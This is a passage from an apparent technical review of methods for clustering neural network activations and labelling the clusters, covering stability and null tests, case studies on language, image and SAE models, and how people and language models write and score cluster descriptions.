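Tuononen and colleagues also proposed changes to the method, including describing each channel by its full distribution of values instead of the average. They tested the clusters on new signals from conditions inside and outside the training range. The original method assigned 91.8% of the signals from inside the range and 15.6% of those from outside it to clusters, while the revised method assigned 79.0% of those from inside and only two signals from outside. They treat this as indirect evidence of better clustering. But nearly all the training data was in one cluster,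 so the test mainly measures whether a new signal resembles the training data. It provides little evidence about whether the divisions between clusters are meaningful.

### Repeating the clustering

Two runs of k-means can differ because of their starting points. To measure agreement, the adjusted Rand index counts pairs of vectors:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs. A and B are the numbers of pairs that share a cluster in the first and second runs, and T is the total number of pairs. The value of S expected by chance is E = AB/T, and M = (A + B)/2.

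In the worked example with k = 2, some starts separate {0, 1, 2} from the other five points, while others separate only 30 from the rest. Comparing these two results gives A = 13, B = 21, S = 9 and T = 28, so the index is −0.10. They agree slightly less than expected by chance, which suggests that k = 2 is a poor choice.

HDBSCAN has no random start, so changing the seed tests only other random steps, such as UMAP. Testing HDBSCAN itself requires new samples. A researcher can draw two overlapping random samples, cluster each separately and compare the labels of the vectors they share. With k-means, a researcher can also fit centroids to two separate samples, label a third group of vectors with each set of centroids and compare the results.

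Counting noise as a cluster can make this comparison misleading. Suppose two HDBSCAN runs on 10,000 vectors label the same 9,000 as noise and each divide the other 1,000 into ten equal clusters, but the assignments in one run are unrelated to those in the other. The adjusted Rand index is 0.99 if noise counts as a cluster, but about 0 on the 1,000 clustered vectors alone. A study should report the index for the vectors that both runs cluster, along with the share of all vectors they make up.

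The results also depend on the sample. Bäuerle and colleagues generally found more patterns as they added images. Separate training and test images gave similar patterns, but night scenes formed a cluster only in the training images. Bäuerle and colleagues accept this variation because they use the method for exploration, but it means that the number of clusters depends on the images as well as the network. The number of regions in Exemplar Partitioning also depends on the inputs. With one fixed threshold at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow found 42 regions for code, 54 for mathematics and 89 for chat.

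Berisha and colleagues measured stability by how much the accuracy of their extracted networks varied across three random samples. The standard deviation fell from 2.3 percentage points with 320 images to 1.0 with 640 and 0.1 with 1,920. This consistent accuracy doesn't show that the same tokens were grouped together each time, because different clusterings can support equally accurate networks.

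### Stability of individual clusters

An overall score can hide a mixture of stable and unstable clusters. To check one cluster, a researcher can find the cluster in another run that overlaps it most and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two clusters' members.

Rumbelow offers a way to predict stability from a single run of Exemplar Partitioning. For a region with |C| members,

D = log₁₀(|C| · c²)

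where c, the coherence, is the length of the average of the members' unit vectors. It is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 gets log₁₀ 250 ≈ 2.4, while one with 50 members and a coherence of 0.9 gets about 1.6. The reasoning is that the mean of many similar vectors should change little when the order of the data changes.

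To test this, Rumbelow built dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five different data orders at each of three thresholds. An algorithm paired the regions of any two dictionaries one to one by the cosine similarity of their means. A region's stability was its average similarity to its partners. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at every threshold. The average matched cosine was 0.80 to 0.83 in the fifth of regions with the highest D and 0.59 to 0.62 in the fifth with the lowest.

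Most of this predictive power comes from size. The logarithm of the member count alone had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone. Dropping regions with low D will therefore remove many rare patterns, some of which may be real. Even the best regions recur only approximately, since a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Rumbelow does not report a matched cosine for unrelated regions, so the 0.6 of the lowest fifth is hard to interpret. The same formula could rank k-means clusters of unit vectors, but that use would need a separate test.

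### Null tests

A stable result can still be an artefact. If the data form one long, featureless cloud, k-means with k = 2 will cut it across the middle every time. Researchers can check for this with a null test, in which they repeat the analysis on data with the structure in question removed.

**Gaussian data with the same covariance** and mean as the prepared vectors show how the method scores data with no separate groups. Simulating them involves fitting a PCA to the prepared vectors, drawing independent normal values with the same variance along each principal direction, and rotating the values back. The simulated vectors should go through every later step, including UMAP, with the same settings as the real ones. If the real data score better than all of 20 simulated sets on a measure chosen beforehand, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 21.

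Real groups also stretch the covariance, so the simulated data can look quite clustered. For the two groups in 768 dimensions, k-means with k = 2 leaves an error of about 768 per vector on a large sample of real data and about 776 on simulated data. The difference is only 1%, but repeated simulations would reveal it. A lower error on the real data shows that they are not normally distributed, but a curved path like the one in the radio network could also cause this. A further check is whether new vectors form two separate peaks when projected onto the line between two centroids.

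**Shuffled labels.** If a cluster seems to match a topic, randomly reassigning the topic labels while keeping the clusters fixed shows how often such a match would occur by chance. This matters most for small clusters. When half of all prompts are harmful, a random cluster of two is entirely harmful about 25% of the time, a cluster of five about 3% and a cluster of ten about 0.1%. Rumbelow applied this test to regions of harmful and harmless prompts in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. At layers 10 to 14, between 23% and 53% of harmful prompts fell in entirely harmful regions. Shuffling the labels reduced this share to nearly zero, so region size alone could not explain the result.

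Rumbelow also tested whether regions correspond between two models. Starting from a Gemma region, the method finds the Llama region that contains the same prompt, then maps the prompt that created that Llama region back to Gemma. At one pair of layers in the instruction-tuned models, 25 of 37 regions mapped back to themselves. With the prompts randomly re-paired between the models, an average of 2.89 regions did so, with a maximum of 11 across 2,000 trials.

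Both tests show that the regions are related to something outside the clustering, but not that there are gaps between them, because arbitrary slices of a continuum can also match labels.

To test whether clusters depend on training, a researcher can run the same inputs through a network with the same architecture but random weights. Clusters that appear equally clearly in the untrained network come from the inputs or the architecture, not from training. Elman's clustering of nouns and verbs lacks this control. Distances in an untrained network may have a different scale, so a researcher should set epsilon for both networks by the same rule, such as a percentile of pairwise distances, instead of reusing the same number.

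Berisha and colleagues replaced parts of their method with random choices in DeiT-B. With random clusters, neurons and routing, accuracy after fine-tuning was 58.6%. Using HDBSCAN's clusters while keeping neurons and routing random raised it to 75.4%. That gain is hard to attribute to the content of the clusters, because neither the choice of neurons nor the routing depended on it. HDBSCAN also determined the number of experts and left the first six layers unchanged because it found no clusters there. A better control would use random clusters of the same sizes in the same layers.

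### A procedure for a new dataset

Suppose a researcher has token activations from one layer and wants to know what groups they contain.

1. Divide the texts into three parts, one for choosing settings, one for checking the result and one for testing descriptions later. Divide by document, because tokens from the same document resemble each other.
2. Fit the preparation steps, such as centring and PCA, on the first part and apply them unchanged to the others.
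3. Decide how rare a pattern the study needs to find. With 20,000 vectors and a target of 0.5%, that is about 100 vectors.
4. For k-means, try k = 10, 30, 100 and 300, with at least ten starts each. Keep the lowest-error run for each k and compare held-out errors. For HDBSCAN, try minimum cluster sizes of 25, 50 and 100 with `min_samples` of 5, 15 and 50, leaving epsilon at zero.
5. For every run, record the number of clusters, the share of vectors in the largest one, the share left as noise and the silhouette or DBCV. If HDBSCAN returns mostly noise or one giant cluster at every setting, consider that the data may be continuous.
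6. Repeat the promising settings on at least five random samples, with new seeds for any random step. Compute the adjusted Rand index on shared vectors, excluding noise, and check which individual clusters return.
7. Run the same settings on 20 Gaussian datasets with the same covariance and on an untrained network. If labels are available, shuffle them and repeat the comparison.
8. Choose the settings and write them down before looking at the second part of the data. Cluster that part once, and report all the clusters and the share of noise, including any clusters that did not return.
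9. If clusters at several levels pass these checks, keep the hierarchy. Use the coarse level for an overview and the finer ones to look for lighter features, then test the descriptions on the third part.

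## Clusters observed in trained networks

When nobody knows the correct groups in advance, researchers have to inspect the clusters and judge whether they reveal anything about the network. In a language model, the simplest explanation for an interpretable cluster is that its members share a token. A transformer starts each token's vector as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token, and every layer adds to it. Much of the embedding can remain after many layers, so a cluster of vectors for "in" may show little except that they all came from that word.

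A cluster may contain both "north" and "south" because their embeddings were already similar before the model processed any surrounding text. If "in" appears in two clusters, the difference must come from the context or the token's position in the text, because its embedding is the same at every occurrence.

One way to measure this is the share of the uncertainty about a vector's cluster that remains once we know its token:

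H(cluster | token) / H(cluster)

The fraction of the cluster labels' entropy that remains once we know the token is 0 if the token determines the cluster and 1 if the two are independent. Suppose half of all tokens are "in", divided equally between two clusters, and the other half are "cat", all in a third. The cluster labels then have an entropy of 1.5 bits, of which 0.5 bits remain once we know the token, so the ratio is one third. An arbitrary split of the "in" tokens into equal halves would give the same ratio, so a researcher also needs to find out what distinguishes the two clusters.

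### A k-means tree for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

In 2026, a researcher used k-means to build a tree of clusters from the layer 20 residual-stream vectors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. The researcher sampled 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, dropped any shorter than 512 tokens and cut the rest to that length. Leaving out each document's first token, this gave nearly 25 million vectors.

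K-means with k = 64 then clustered a random sample of one million vectors, each centred and rescaled to length one. K-means with k = 2 next split each cluster's members into two groups. Five rounds of splitting produced 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 small clusters, or leaves.

Every vector in the full set went to the leaf with the nearest centroid, and so also to the higher-level clusters containing that leaf. A vector's first-level cluster is therefore not always the one with the nearest first-level centroid. Suppose one first-level cluster is centred at 0, with leaves at −4 and 4, and another at 10, with leaves at 7 and 13. A vector at 5.4 is closer to 10 than to 0, but its nearest leaf is the one at 4, so it goes to the cluster centred at 0.

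The researcher described six of the 64 first-level clusters, which contained adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones. At the next level, the physical nouns divided into objects and spaces, and the others into concepts and groups. This resembles Elman's tree, in which nouns divided into animate and inanimate.

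Other splits made no obvious sense. When the verb cluster split, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides. Some other splits also put the same tokens in both halves, and some clusters narrowed to a single word. The tree contains 1,984 two-way splits, and the researcher does not say how many were meaningful.

Three leaves for the word "in", all from the same first-level cluster, are the best evidence that these clusters reflect context. One contains "in" after a verb, another contains "in" in medical text, and the third contains "In" at the start of a sentence. The third is the least informative because "In" with a capital letter is a different token with its own embedding. The other two seem to separate occurrences of the same token by grammar and subject matter.

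A word as common as "in" is expected to have several leaves. If it makes up 1.5% of tokens, it would fill about 30 leaves of average size, and k-means also tends to split common words, as Slabbert and colleagues found for speech. The useful finding is that the leaves correspond to recognisable differences in use. However, the researcher labelled them by reading examples, and the interface shows the vectors nearest the centroid first. Vectors near the boundary between two leaves may fit the labels much less well.

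The researcher also searched for consecutive tokens whose vectors fell in a chosen series of leaves. The first leaf contained "was" and "were", the second contained either construction or inauguration verbs, and the third contained "in", "by" or "to". Searches for all six combinations returned coherent passages. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an ordinary text search for "was" followed by a verb such as "built" and then "in" would also return coherent passages.

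The study's automated judging test also cannot settle whether the clusters reflect context. A language model usually distinguished a cluster's examples from a random mixture, but it could do the same if every cluster contained only one token. Clustering the embeddings would show how much of the tree exists before the network adds any context. The researcher leaves another useful control, an untrained network, to future work.

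### Token and theme in Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues looked more directly at the role of individual tokens in their mixtures of factor analyzers. They sampled regions from mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, trained on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-5-mini to label each sampled region as broad or narrow, based on 25 contexts that fitted it well. For example, a Llama region covering several film genres counted as broad, and one centred on the token "National" counted as narrow.

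The instructions for human annotators define a region as narrow if its examples share the same token or nearly the same sentence structure, and as broad if they contain different tokens on one theme. As the number of regions rose, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow. Llama's share of narrow regions also rose, but most of its regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000. This is fairly direct evidence that Gemma's smaller regions tend to follow the current token, while Llama's more often group several tokens.

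A broad region could form without any information from the surrounding text, though, because related words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" are likely to have similar embeddings. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models may come partly from how they normalise activations and compute attention. Llama is also about four times as large, and a comparison of two models can't separate these explanations.

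The paper is inconsistent about the size of this survey. It reports sampling 250 regions from every mixture, "600 in total", but two models, two layers and three sizes make 12 mixtures, which would give 3,000 regions. A total of 600 would mean 50 per mixture. For a share near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 250 regions and 7 with 50. Either sample size would clearly show a change from mostly broad to mostly narrow, but a small difference between two mixtures might not be clear.

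The labels were also checked on only a small test sample. Three human annotators and GPT-5-mini agreed on all 29 regions, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%.

The way activations vary around the centre of a narrow region can still contain information about context, which a cluster label alone would lose. In the "National" region, one direction of variation is associated with words such as "League" and "Football", and another with "Commission" and "Congress". A Gemma region for "developing" has separate directions for developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development.

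Agreement about these directions was weaker. When people labelled 58 of them as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form), their average Cohen's kappa was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini's agreement with the human annotators was somewhat higher, at 0.44. The labels are therefore uncertain, but in the survey, variation was more often syntactic in narrow regions and semantic in broad ones, and semantic variation became more common as the number of regions grew.

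Neighbouring regions often share a theme. Shafran and colleagues again used a language model as the judge, this time to compare 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%, which implies that about 39% of all the neighbours did. In one example, separate regions for happiness and surprise were part of a larger neighbourhood of emotions. This suggests that one cluster may cover only part of a concept, but Shafran and colleagues give no comparable figure for randomly chosen regions.

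### HDBSCAN clusters in GPT-2 small

The HDBSCAN clusters that Black and colleagues reported in 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the results depend on the algorithm's input. For GPT-2 small, the researchers clustered the MLP's pre-activations, which are its neurons' values before the nonlinearity. Each vector came from one token in a random sample of the Pile's test set.

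HDBSCAN found readable groups even in binary codes that recorded only whether each neuron was above or below its threshold, not how strongly it activated. The distance between two codes was the number of neurons whose state differed. Some codes covered the 3,072 MLP neurons in each of the last three layers, for a total of 9,216 bits.

Some early-layer clusters grouped similar tokens, such as "http" and "https". Later layers had clusters for groups of patients in medical trials, strings of DNA and emotional states. One cluster of binary codes contained decimal points. The network had apparently distinguished them from the same character at the end of a sentence, although the preceding digit would be enough to do that. Another cluster grouped different expressions for spans of time, but similarities between their word embeddings could explain this.

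A more unusual cluster seemed to contain words followed by commas. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector at a word cannot depend on a later comma. If the description is right, the cluster must reflect a prediction of a comma, based on the word and the text before it. But Black and colleagues were unsure of this description and put a question mark after an alternative.

They gave no count or share of noise points to support their claim that most clusters had a single meaning. Some of the examples are also not independent, since at least three of those printed for one layer-0 cluster come from the same passage of dialogue. When many of a cluster's members come from one document, the cluster's apparent theme may reflect that document rather than a pattern the network uses elsewhere.

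### Families of SAE features

In a cluster of SAE decoder directions, each point is a feature rather than a token occurrence. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applied HDBSCAN to the decoder directions of residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, using cosine similarity. One set of results used a minimum cluster size of 3, `min_samples` of 3 and an epsilon of 0.3.

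HDBSCAN labeled over 90% of the features as noise in every Gemma layer. In GPT-2 small, the best result was in layer 4, where it assigned about 35% of features to clusters. For an SAE with 24,576 features, that is about 8,600 features.

The large amount of noise may reflect how the features are arranged rather than a failure of the algorithm. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.036. If most SAE features are unrelated, their directions will be nearly perpendicular and no dense group will form around them. The GPT-2 SAE has 32 features per dimension, compared with about seven for the Gemma SAE of roughly 16,000 features. A larger dictionary may divide one property among more features, creating more close neighbours. This could explain part of the difference between the models, but testing it would require SAEs of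 several sizes for the same model.

All the clusters that the team describes in detail come from GPT-2 small:

| Layer | Number of features | Apparent subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | compass directions |
| 5 | 8 | days of the week and "yesterday" |
| 5 | 5 | uses of the word "side" |
| 8 | 11 | cooking |

The compass cluster has four features for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. The SAEs in this collection read the residual stream before each layer, so at layer 0, before any attention has taken place, the vector contains only the token's embedding and information about its position. The cluster therefore shows that GPT-2 gives related embeddings to words such as "northern" and "southern", but it can't show that the network recognises compass directions from context.

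The weekday features come from layer 5, where context could already have affected the vectors. A two-dimensional PCA of these features also reproduced a nonlinear arrangement that earlier work had found for days of the week. But weekday names are a small set of similar tokens, and their embeddings may explain much of the grouping.

HDBSCAN grouped features that the SAE had learned for different uses of the word "side" into one cluster. The cluster as a whole corresponds to the token, and its members differ by the context in which the word appears. Another cluster contained features for different uses of "points", including percentage points and points in a score. Replacing the features in such a cluster with a single label would lose the distinctions between uses, which are more informative than the shared token.

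The cooking cluster is the best candidate for a grouping that goes beyond individual words. Six of its 11 automatic descriptions mention food or baking. The other five mention punctuation, numbers, spatial relationships or adjustments to a setting. The team proposes that all 11 features relate to cooking and that the individual descriptions miss this. If so, a feature for punctuation in recipes belongs with one for olive oil because of the surrounding text. But the six food features could also have dominated the description of the whole cluster. Checking how often the other five activate outside recipes would help decide between these explanations.

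These examples are a small selection. The weekday cluster is number 1,296 in its layer, so HDBSCAN must have found well over a thousand clusters there, but the team does not report what share were readable. In a reply to a comment, the team said k-means and agglomerative clustering had given mixed results.

### Concepts in image networks

Image networks raise a similar question, since patches may cluster together only because they look alike. Around 2019, researchers began to cut photographs into segments, run each segment through a network and group the activations with k-means. This could separate parts of a scene, such as a wheel and the road beneath it, without anyone labelling them first.

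Black and colleagues formed each vector from all the channel values at one position in an intermediate layer of InceptionV1. Each vector describes part of the image, so an animal in one corner and the background elsewhere can have separate vectors. HDBSCAN found clusters for specific types of animal. They chose the clusters to display at random from those with enough images, which makes the examples more convincing than hand-picked ones.

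Bäuerle and colleagues clustered the activations of whole layers and found, for example, a cluster of people holding fish. Later work by Bağcı and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues studied single neurons, so the question has shifted from which concepts a layer contains to how many different meanings one neuron has.

Photographs of people holding fish can look different from one another, so their cluster probably reflects more than matching colours or textures. Clustering raw pixels or the activations of an untrained network would test this.

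### Harmful and harmless prompts

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which continues text, to follow requests and usually to refuse harmful ones. Rumbelow used Exemplar Partitioning to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The inputs were 1,176 harmful prompts from five safety datasets and 1,176 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

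The method grouped the activations at each prompt's final token, separately for every layer and without using the labels. Rumbelow then counted how many harmful prompts fell in regions that contained no harmless ones. For the tuned models, the table shows the layer with the best separation:

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions, base model | 2–23%, depending on layer | 23–53% at layers 10–14, 18% at the last layer |
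| Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions, tuned model | 99% | 100% |
| Wholly harmful regions, tuned model | 37, averaging 31.5 prompts | 91, averaging 12.9 prompts |
| Wholly harmless regions, tuned model | 119, averaging 9.6 prompts | 68, averaging 17.2 prompts |

The current token almost certainly can't explain this result. Every prompt used the model's chat format, which ends with formatting tokens, so the final token should be the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Any difference between their vectors must come from earlier in the text. The separation is therefore clearer evidence that activations reflect context than any of the word clusters are.

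The measure is also strict, especially for large regions. If each member of a region of 31 prompts had just a 1% chance of being harmless, about 27% of such regions would contain at least one harmless prompt and fail the test. For regions of ten, about 10% would fail. A score of 99% with Gemma's large regions therefore requires very little mixing. A low score in a base model does not mean its regions are evenly mixed, because a single harmless prompt can disqualify a large region.

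More regions generally make complete separation easier, but tuned models still score higher than base models when they have similar numbers of regions. Gemma's base model scored 23% with 49 regions at layer 13, while its tuned model scored 54% with 57 regions at layer 8. Llama's base model scored 38% with 59 regions, and its tuned model scored 87% with 65.

The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so the regions could reflect vocabulary. To test this, Rumbelow represented each prompt by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those rare across the collection. K-means with 161 clusters placed only 27% of harmful prompts in clusters with no harmless ones. Simple overlap in wording therefore does not explain the result, but the two sets may still differ in length, tone or the kind of task they request. Harmless requests with the same topics and style as the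 harmful ones would better test whether the regions represent harmfulness.

The comparison with base models also has a weakness. Pretraining does little to teach a base model what the chat format means, so the model may not gather information about the whole prompt at the final formatting token. Vectors from earlier tokens could separate the prompts better. Clustering the average vector of each prompt's own tokens would help show whether tuning created the distinction or mainly moved it to the position Rumbelow measured.

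A prompt's region is not enough to predict whether the model will refuse it. Of the 34 harmful prompts that the tuned Gemma model answered, 32 were in wholly harmful regions at the layer with the best separation. For Llama, the figure was 75 of 78.

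## From a cluster to a description of its inputs

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups of vectors. To describe a group with a statement such as "these are words from medical text", a researcher has to read the inputs behind the vectors, describe what those inputs share, and test the description on inputs not used to write it.

### From vectors to a tested label

The steps are the same for k-means and HDBSCAN:

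1. Look up the token behind each vector and the text around it, which requires storing each vector's document and position. If the model reads from left to right, mark the text after the token, because it cannot have affected the vector.
2. Read about 20 members from near the cluster's centre, 20 chosen at random and 20 from near its edge. Take at most one or two from any document.
3. Read a random sample from the nearest other cluster.
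4. Write a label that fits the random members as well as the central ones and excludes the neighbouring cluster.
5. Give the label to a person or language model that has not seen the clusters, and ask which of a set of new inputs it fits.
6. Compare the answers with the clusters those inputs actually fall in, and report precision and recall.

Several labels can fit the same cluster. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. One cluster contains "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" alongside "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". They labelled it feminine roles and took it as a sign of bias, since the housekeeper's gender isn't stated in the sentences. But "looking after a home or children" fits these words equally well. It may fit another member, "housekeeping", better, since that word comes from a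 headline about welfare staff and isn't a role. The labels could be tested on new words. If "actress" and "queen" fall in the cluster but "butler" and "father" don't, the gender label is better. The opposite result would favour the household label.

In step 6, precision is the share of accepted inputs that belong to the cluster, and recall is the share of its members that the judge accepts. Precision depends heavily on how many non-members the test includes. Suppose a cluster contains 1% of all tokens, and a judge with the label accepts 45 of 50 members and 5 of 50 other tokens. Precision and recall are both 90%. But 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would contain 100 members and 9,900 others, and the judge would accept 90 of the members and 990 of the others. Precision would then be 90/1,080, or about 8%. In general,

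precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the cluster's share of all tokens, r is recall and f is the share of non-members that the judge accepts. Fifty non-members are too few to estimate f for a small cluster. Even if the judge rejected all 50, f could still be as high as 6%, which would leave precision at about 13%.

It is better to measure precision directly, by applying the label to a large amount of new text and checking which cluster each accepted token falls in. Measuring recall requires a separate random sample of cluster members. If the judge accepts 40 out of 50, estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The test should also include tokens from the nearest other cluster, because a label such as "the word 'in'" can distinguish the cluster from random tokens but not from a neighbouring cluster that also consists of "in".

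### What differs between k-means and HDBSCAN

K-means provides each member's distance to its centroid, and the members with the smallest distances are the most central. Comparing that distance with the distance to the next nearest centroid identifies members near a boundary, for which the two distances are similar. A vector that is far from its own centroid but much farther from every other is unusual, but not near a boundary.

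The centroid may not match any real activation, so a researcher should read the inputs whose activations are nearest to it rather than treat the centroid as a typical input.

K-means assigns every vector to a cluster, even vectors that fit none well. If such vectors make up 15% of a cluster, a correct label may have a recall of only 85%. Widening the label to "medical words and other technical terms" might raise recall, but it would lower precision and hide that the cluster is mixed.

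With HDBSCAN, the researcher can choose examples by membership probability instead of distance to a centroid. Members with high probabilities come from dense parts of the cluster and make good first examples. Many members can tie at 1, so the researcher should choose among them at random. A long or curved cluster may have dense parts far from one another, and its mean may lie in an empty region between them.

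The points that HDBSCAN leaves as noise get no description, although a cluster's label may fit them too. Suppose 10,000 inputs mention a date, and HDBSCAN puts 1,000 of them in one cluster and leaves 9,000 as noise. The label "mentions a date" then has a precision of 10% if noise points count as non-members and 100% if the test leaves them out. A study should report both figures. Researchers should also read some of the noise inputs that mention dates, because the cluster may have a narrower meaning, such as dates at the start of news articles.

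### Frequent words and known tags

The simplest way to find a label is to count the words in a cluster's members and their contexts, then compare each word's frequency with its frequency in the rest of the data. If "patients" makes up 1% of the words around the members and 0.01% elsewhere, it is a hundred times as common there and probably belongs in the label. A word like "the", at 6% around the members and 5% elsewhere, does almost nothing to distinguish the cluster.

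Research on clusters of scientific papers supports using distinctive words to label clusters. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that language models consistently produced robust and distinct labels when given distinguishing terms from titles and abstracts. Labeling from the titles of highly cited papers was less reliable because these papers are often unrepresentative of their clusters.

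Researchers can also describe a cluster with existing tags, such as parts of speech. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) matched a cluster to a tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag, and considered only clusters with more than five different words. This method is quick and repeatable, but it can find only categories that are already defined. Researchers also need to compare the match with the tag's overall frequency, because a 95% match means little if 90% of all words have the tag.

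### Input attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each input token contributed to a number that the network computes. One common method, Integrated Gradients, moves the input in small steps from a baseline b, such as all zeros, to its real value x. The contribution of input entry i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

where F is the number to explain. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(b).

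To label a cluster, a researcher can set F to the similarity between a member's vector and the centroid. If earlier words such as "patients" and "dose" contribute most to F in a cluster of vectors for the word "in", the label should mention the medical context. The researcher can check this by replacing those words and seeing whether the vector leaves the cluster.

LACOAT, the hierarchical clustering system that Yu and colleagues later compared with k-means, uses attribution to explain individual predictions. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) set F to the model's prediction and selected the words that accounted for half of the total attribution. A classifier then matched each selected word's vector to a cluster, and ChatGPT described how the cluster related to the input.

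### The logit lens

The logit lens reads an activation vector as if it were the model's output. After the last layer, a language model normalises the vector h and multiplies it by a matrix U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(h)

A higher score means that the model gives the token a higher probability of coming next. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and Rumbelow uses it to label regions. A researcher can replace h with a cluster's centroid and read the tokens with the highest scores.

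These tokens may describe the model's predictions for the next token rather than the cluster's members. For example, a cluster of "in" before years could give "1998" and "2003", though every member comes from the word "in".

The common offset can also affect the result. If we ignore normalisation, the scores for a centroid c are

U · c = U · μ + U · (c − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. The term U · μ is the same for every cluster and may put the same tokens at the top of every list. Using c − μ instead gives the tokens whose scores the cluster raises above the average.

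How well the lens works also depends on the layer, because an earlier layer may represent information in a form that U can't decode. It may fail near the output too. In Rumbelow's secret-word test, which compared region means with token embeddings in a similar way, "gold" was readable at layer 36 but not at layer 40.

### Labels written by language models

A language model can read a cluster's members and write the label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) did this for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked. The estimated cost was $200 per million features. Passages this short would not show a pattern that depends on text more than 32 tokens back.

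When the model was given only the passages with the strongest activations, it often wrote concise, specific labels that missed much of the feature's range. Random passages led to labels that covered more varied cases but sometimes described the strongest activations less well. Sampling evenly across ten levels of activation strength could produce labels too broad to be useful. Choosing a cluster's passages by distance to the centroid is likely to have the same effects, so a label from a mixed sample still needs a precision test.

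### Annotation by people and by language models

The BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues set the pattern for later annotation work. They took the final-layer vectors of about 210,000 words from news text and grouped them into 1,000 clusters with Ward's method. Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences in which the words appeared. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. They also judged whether it could merge with its neighbour in the tree to form a larger meaningful group.

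After the annotators resolved their disagreements, 243 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful, as did 142 of 187 possible mergers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 for the question about single clusters. Because most answers were "yes", this corresponds to agreement on roughly 91% of pairs of answers. Only 30% of all 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, even though a match required only 90% of the words to share the tag. Relying on existing tags would therefore have missed many groups that people could name. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour contained those used for sums of money.

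The 87.1% is hard to interpret because the annotators saw no random groups for comparison, and any relation between the words counted as meaningful, including a shared ending. Dalvi and colleagues had removed function words and any word that occurred more than ten times, so the result provides little evidence about clusters of common words.

Later studies used language models to label the clusters. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label clusters from hierarchical clustering. They found its labels accurate and richer in meaning than human ones, and released 39,000 annotated concepts.

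*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya et al., 2025) applied k-means with k = 350 to activations from models trained on program code. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters, and GPT-4o then labelled the same clusters. Given only the tokens, GPT-4o labelled a cluster of "<" as an opening bracket, although in those programs the symbol marked a constraint on a data type. When the prompt included code context and worked examples, 95.8% of its labels were acceptable. Its labels described meaning better than the students' labels did for 83.2% of clusters, but described syntax better for only 38.4%.

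These figures come from one expert, who answered questions such as whether "GPT-4o's" label was superior to the human one. The wording showed which label came from GPT-4o, so the expert's expectations could have affected the answers. A richer label also makes more claims that could be false. The questionnaire did not test whether the labels predicted which new tokens would fall in a cluster.

In LACOAT's evaluation, four annotators judged explanations for 50 test cases. They generally found the clusters relevant and helpful, but had mixed opinions of ChatGPT's written explanations, which mostly helped when the model's prediction was correct. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT usually replied that it found no relationship between the cluster and the input, and most annotators considered this a hindrance. That reply is useful for labelling, however, because a tool that can report no common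 theme is less likely to invent one.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a more objective question. Annotators look at a word cloud of a cluster and guess what the model predicted for a film review, so each answer is right or wrong. But the study has only 19 reviews, so one review can change the result by about five percentage points.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

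Paulo and colleagues treat a feature's label as a classifier, which should separate inputs that activate the feature from those that don't. In their detection test, a language model uses the label to predict whether a passage contains an activating token. In their fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A label that names the token but not its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both tests also work for clusters if the model predicts cluster membership instead of activation.

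Researchers can also test a label by having a language model write new texts that fit it, a method that *Circuit Insights* includes in its overview of label tests. For a cluster, they would check whether the new texts' vectors fall inside it. This can expose a label that is too broad, but it can't find members that the label doesn't describe.

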